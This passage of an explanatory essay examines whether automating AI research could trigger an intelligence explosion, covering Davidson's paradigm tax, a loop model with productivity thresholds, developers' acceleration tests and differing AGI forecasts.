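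Transformer reports that people on both sides of the argument about an intelligence explosion mostly accept this. Finding out which medicines slow human ageing might take 60 years, even for a very capable AI system. The system could reduce the number of trials by predicting their results, but someone would first have to show that its predictions were accurate.

A lack of data could slow AI systems in crossing the human range even where feedback is quick. Reed argues on this basis that AI must learn much of its work in the real economy. AI systems may therefore surpass people at mathematics and programming years before they do so at running a school.

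### Davidson's paradigm tax

AI systems seem well placed to cross the human range quickly in AI research, because the experiments run on computers and AI companies can observe all the work. But Tom Davidson points out in his Forethought essay a difficulty that appears just as AI systems start to succeed.

He starts from AI-human parity, his term for the point at which a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers, who would have no AI developed after 2020. He expects that the AI systems would still need far more data than people to learn something new.

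This would be a particular problem with AI systems' own inventions. If they invented something as important as the transformer, there would be no mass of human tutorials and programs to learn it from. They might then be worse than people at using their own inventions, even if they were as good as people at using older techniques.

Davidson calls the effort needed to overcome this the paradigm tax. A company could have its AI systems write a million varied examples of the new technique, but that would use computing power, and systems often learn less from AI-written examples than from human-written ones. It could also look for training methods that need fewer examples. Or it could avoid unfamiliar techniques, but that would also slow progress because some of the best ideas might be among them.

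He expects a similar handicap at each step, as with the human-quality ceiling. It would slow progress, but progress would still accelerate. The handicap would disappear once AI systems could learn as efficiently as people.

But the tax could grow before then. A small change to the transformer would leave most existing explanations useful, but a completely different kind of system might make nearly all of them irrelevant. If AI research moved further from human ideas with every step, the tax would rise until someone found a more efficient way to learn. Davidson thinks there are several promising ways to do that, but nobody knows how long it would take.

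He worries more about computing power than data. If better algorithms depend on ever larger training runs, software might improve only half as fast once the supply of computing power stopped growing. He says this could plausibly prevent an explosion driven by software alone.

### Whether the research loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues show why Good's intelligence explosion wouldn't automatically follow from building a machine that designs machines better than people do. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and a better model may add little to research that is limited by something else.

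They ask when AI would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed. In a simplified version of their model, this happens if

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The first term is the percentage improvement in algorithms for each 1% increase in research effort. Its estimated value is 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. The last term is the 6.5 from Epoch's data. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

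Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive. To estimate the effect, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was unclear and may have been zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. A gain of 15% per point would have made the engineers about nine times as productive.

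Suppose a company permanently increases its research effort by 1%. Its algorithms eventually become 1% more efficient than they would have been, which adds 0.065 points to the index. At 9% per point, that increases research effort by another 0.6%, which leads to a further increase of about 0.3%, and so on. The increases shrink and add up to about 2.4%. At 15% per point, each increase would be about as large as the one before, and they would continue indefinitely.

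So the loop may already make progress considerably faster without being able to sustain an acceleration. But the estimate is fragile. People's reports of their own productivity are often too high, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure very likely is. The threshold is just as uncertain, because researchers disagree about how quickly algorithms have improved. If we keep the other estimates fixed, the threshold changes as follows:

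| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

All three rates come from studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite, though these don't all measure the same part of AI development. If the highest rate is right, the estimated 9% gain would already exceed the threshold. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower than assumed and the threshold is higher.

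The effect of capability on research also seems to be increasing. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. In METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is most useful for showing which numbers AI companies would have to publish before anyone could make a better calculation.

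An acceleration could also stop soon after it started. Suppose training a model has two necessary parts that each cost $50 million, and AI systems learn to do one of them a hundred times as efficiently. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and further improvements to the same part can save at most another $500,000. Progress would then slow unless AI systems could also improve the other part.

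AI systems might rapidly get better at improving algorithms without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near future than a broad one, and expect it to be greatest in software, mathematics and other work that is easy to check. They add that a narrow system might discover a much more efficient way to learn, which could lead to broad progress.

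*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a second loop, in which more capable AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more research. The two loops together could produce explosive growth even if neither could do so alone. But the second loop would probably be slower, because it takes time to build factories and data centres.

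### Has progress already doubled?

AI developers use simpler tests to detect an acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has used the test of whether AI could compress two years of progress into one, measured against the average rate from 2018 to 2024. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a stricter test. AI would have to enable the company to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep doing so for several months.

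Doubling the rate of progress is harder than it sounds. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, it must grow a hundredfold to fit two years of progress into one, and a thousandfold to fit three. In a METR survey published in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the rate of progress would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, gave 8%.

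Whether progress has doubled also depends on which earlier period it is compared with. Epoch found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which is nearly a doubling. The rate has been steady since then. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose by about 16 points a year, close to the trend since 2024.

Neither comparison shows whether AI caused the change. Developers could have sped up progress by hiring more people or buying more computers. To attribute a doubling to AI, they would have to estimate how fast progress would have been without it. That gets harder as fewer researchers work without AI.

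### Forecasts of different events

Dated forecasts can look much further apart than they are, because forecasters are often predicting different things.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | An AI system that could build its own successor without people | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
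| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | Most of its panel agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition |

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. About 1,800 people answered the first question and 1,900 answered the second. The weaker standard is a list of tests, including school-level mathematics and an old video game. The stronger one also requires the system to assemble a complicated model car, so slow progress in robotics could keep a system from meeting it even if AI had surpassed everyone at intellectual work. The two dates are four years apart mostly because the stronger standard requires the system to do more.

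The Forecasting Research Institute has a more demanding definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A single occupation in which AI lags could therefore delay the date by years. The panel's members must also agree that the definition has been met, which could take a while.

The institute's dates, including its median of 2050, apply only if the panel agrees AGI exists before 2100. Its experts gave that a median chance of 80%. If these figures were one person's opinion, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be half of 80%, or 40%. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

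The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes capable of transforming the world less than a year after it automates its own improvement. The group's April 2026 update used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months for time horizons. Transformer reports that Kokotajlo moved his expected dates later by a few years, then brought them forward by 11 months.

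The sceptics Transformer interviewed think that the discoveries needed might instead take five years, 20 years or longer, even with AI doing much of the research. They could be right even if AI is able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, as Clark thinks is likely.
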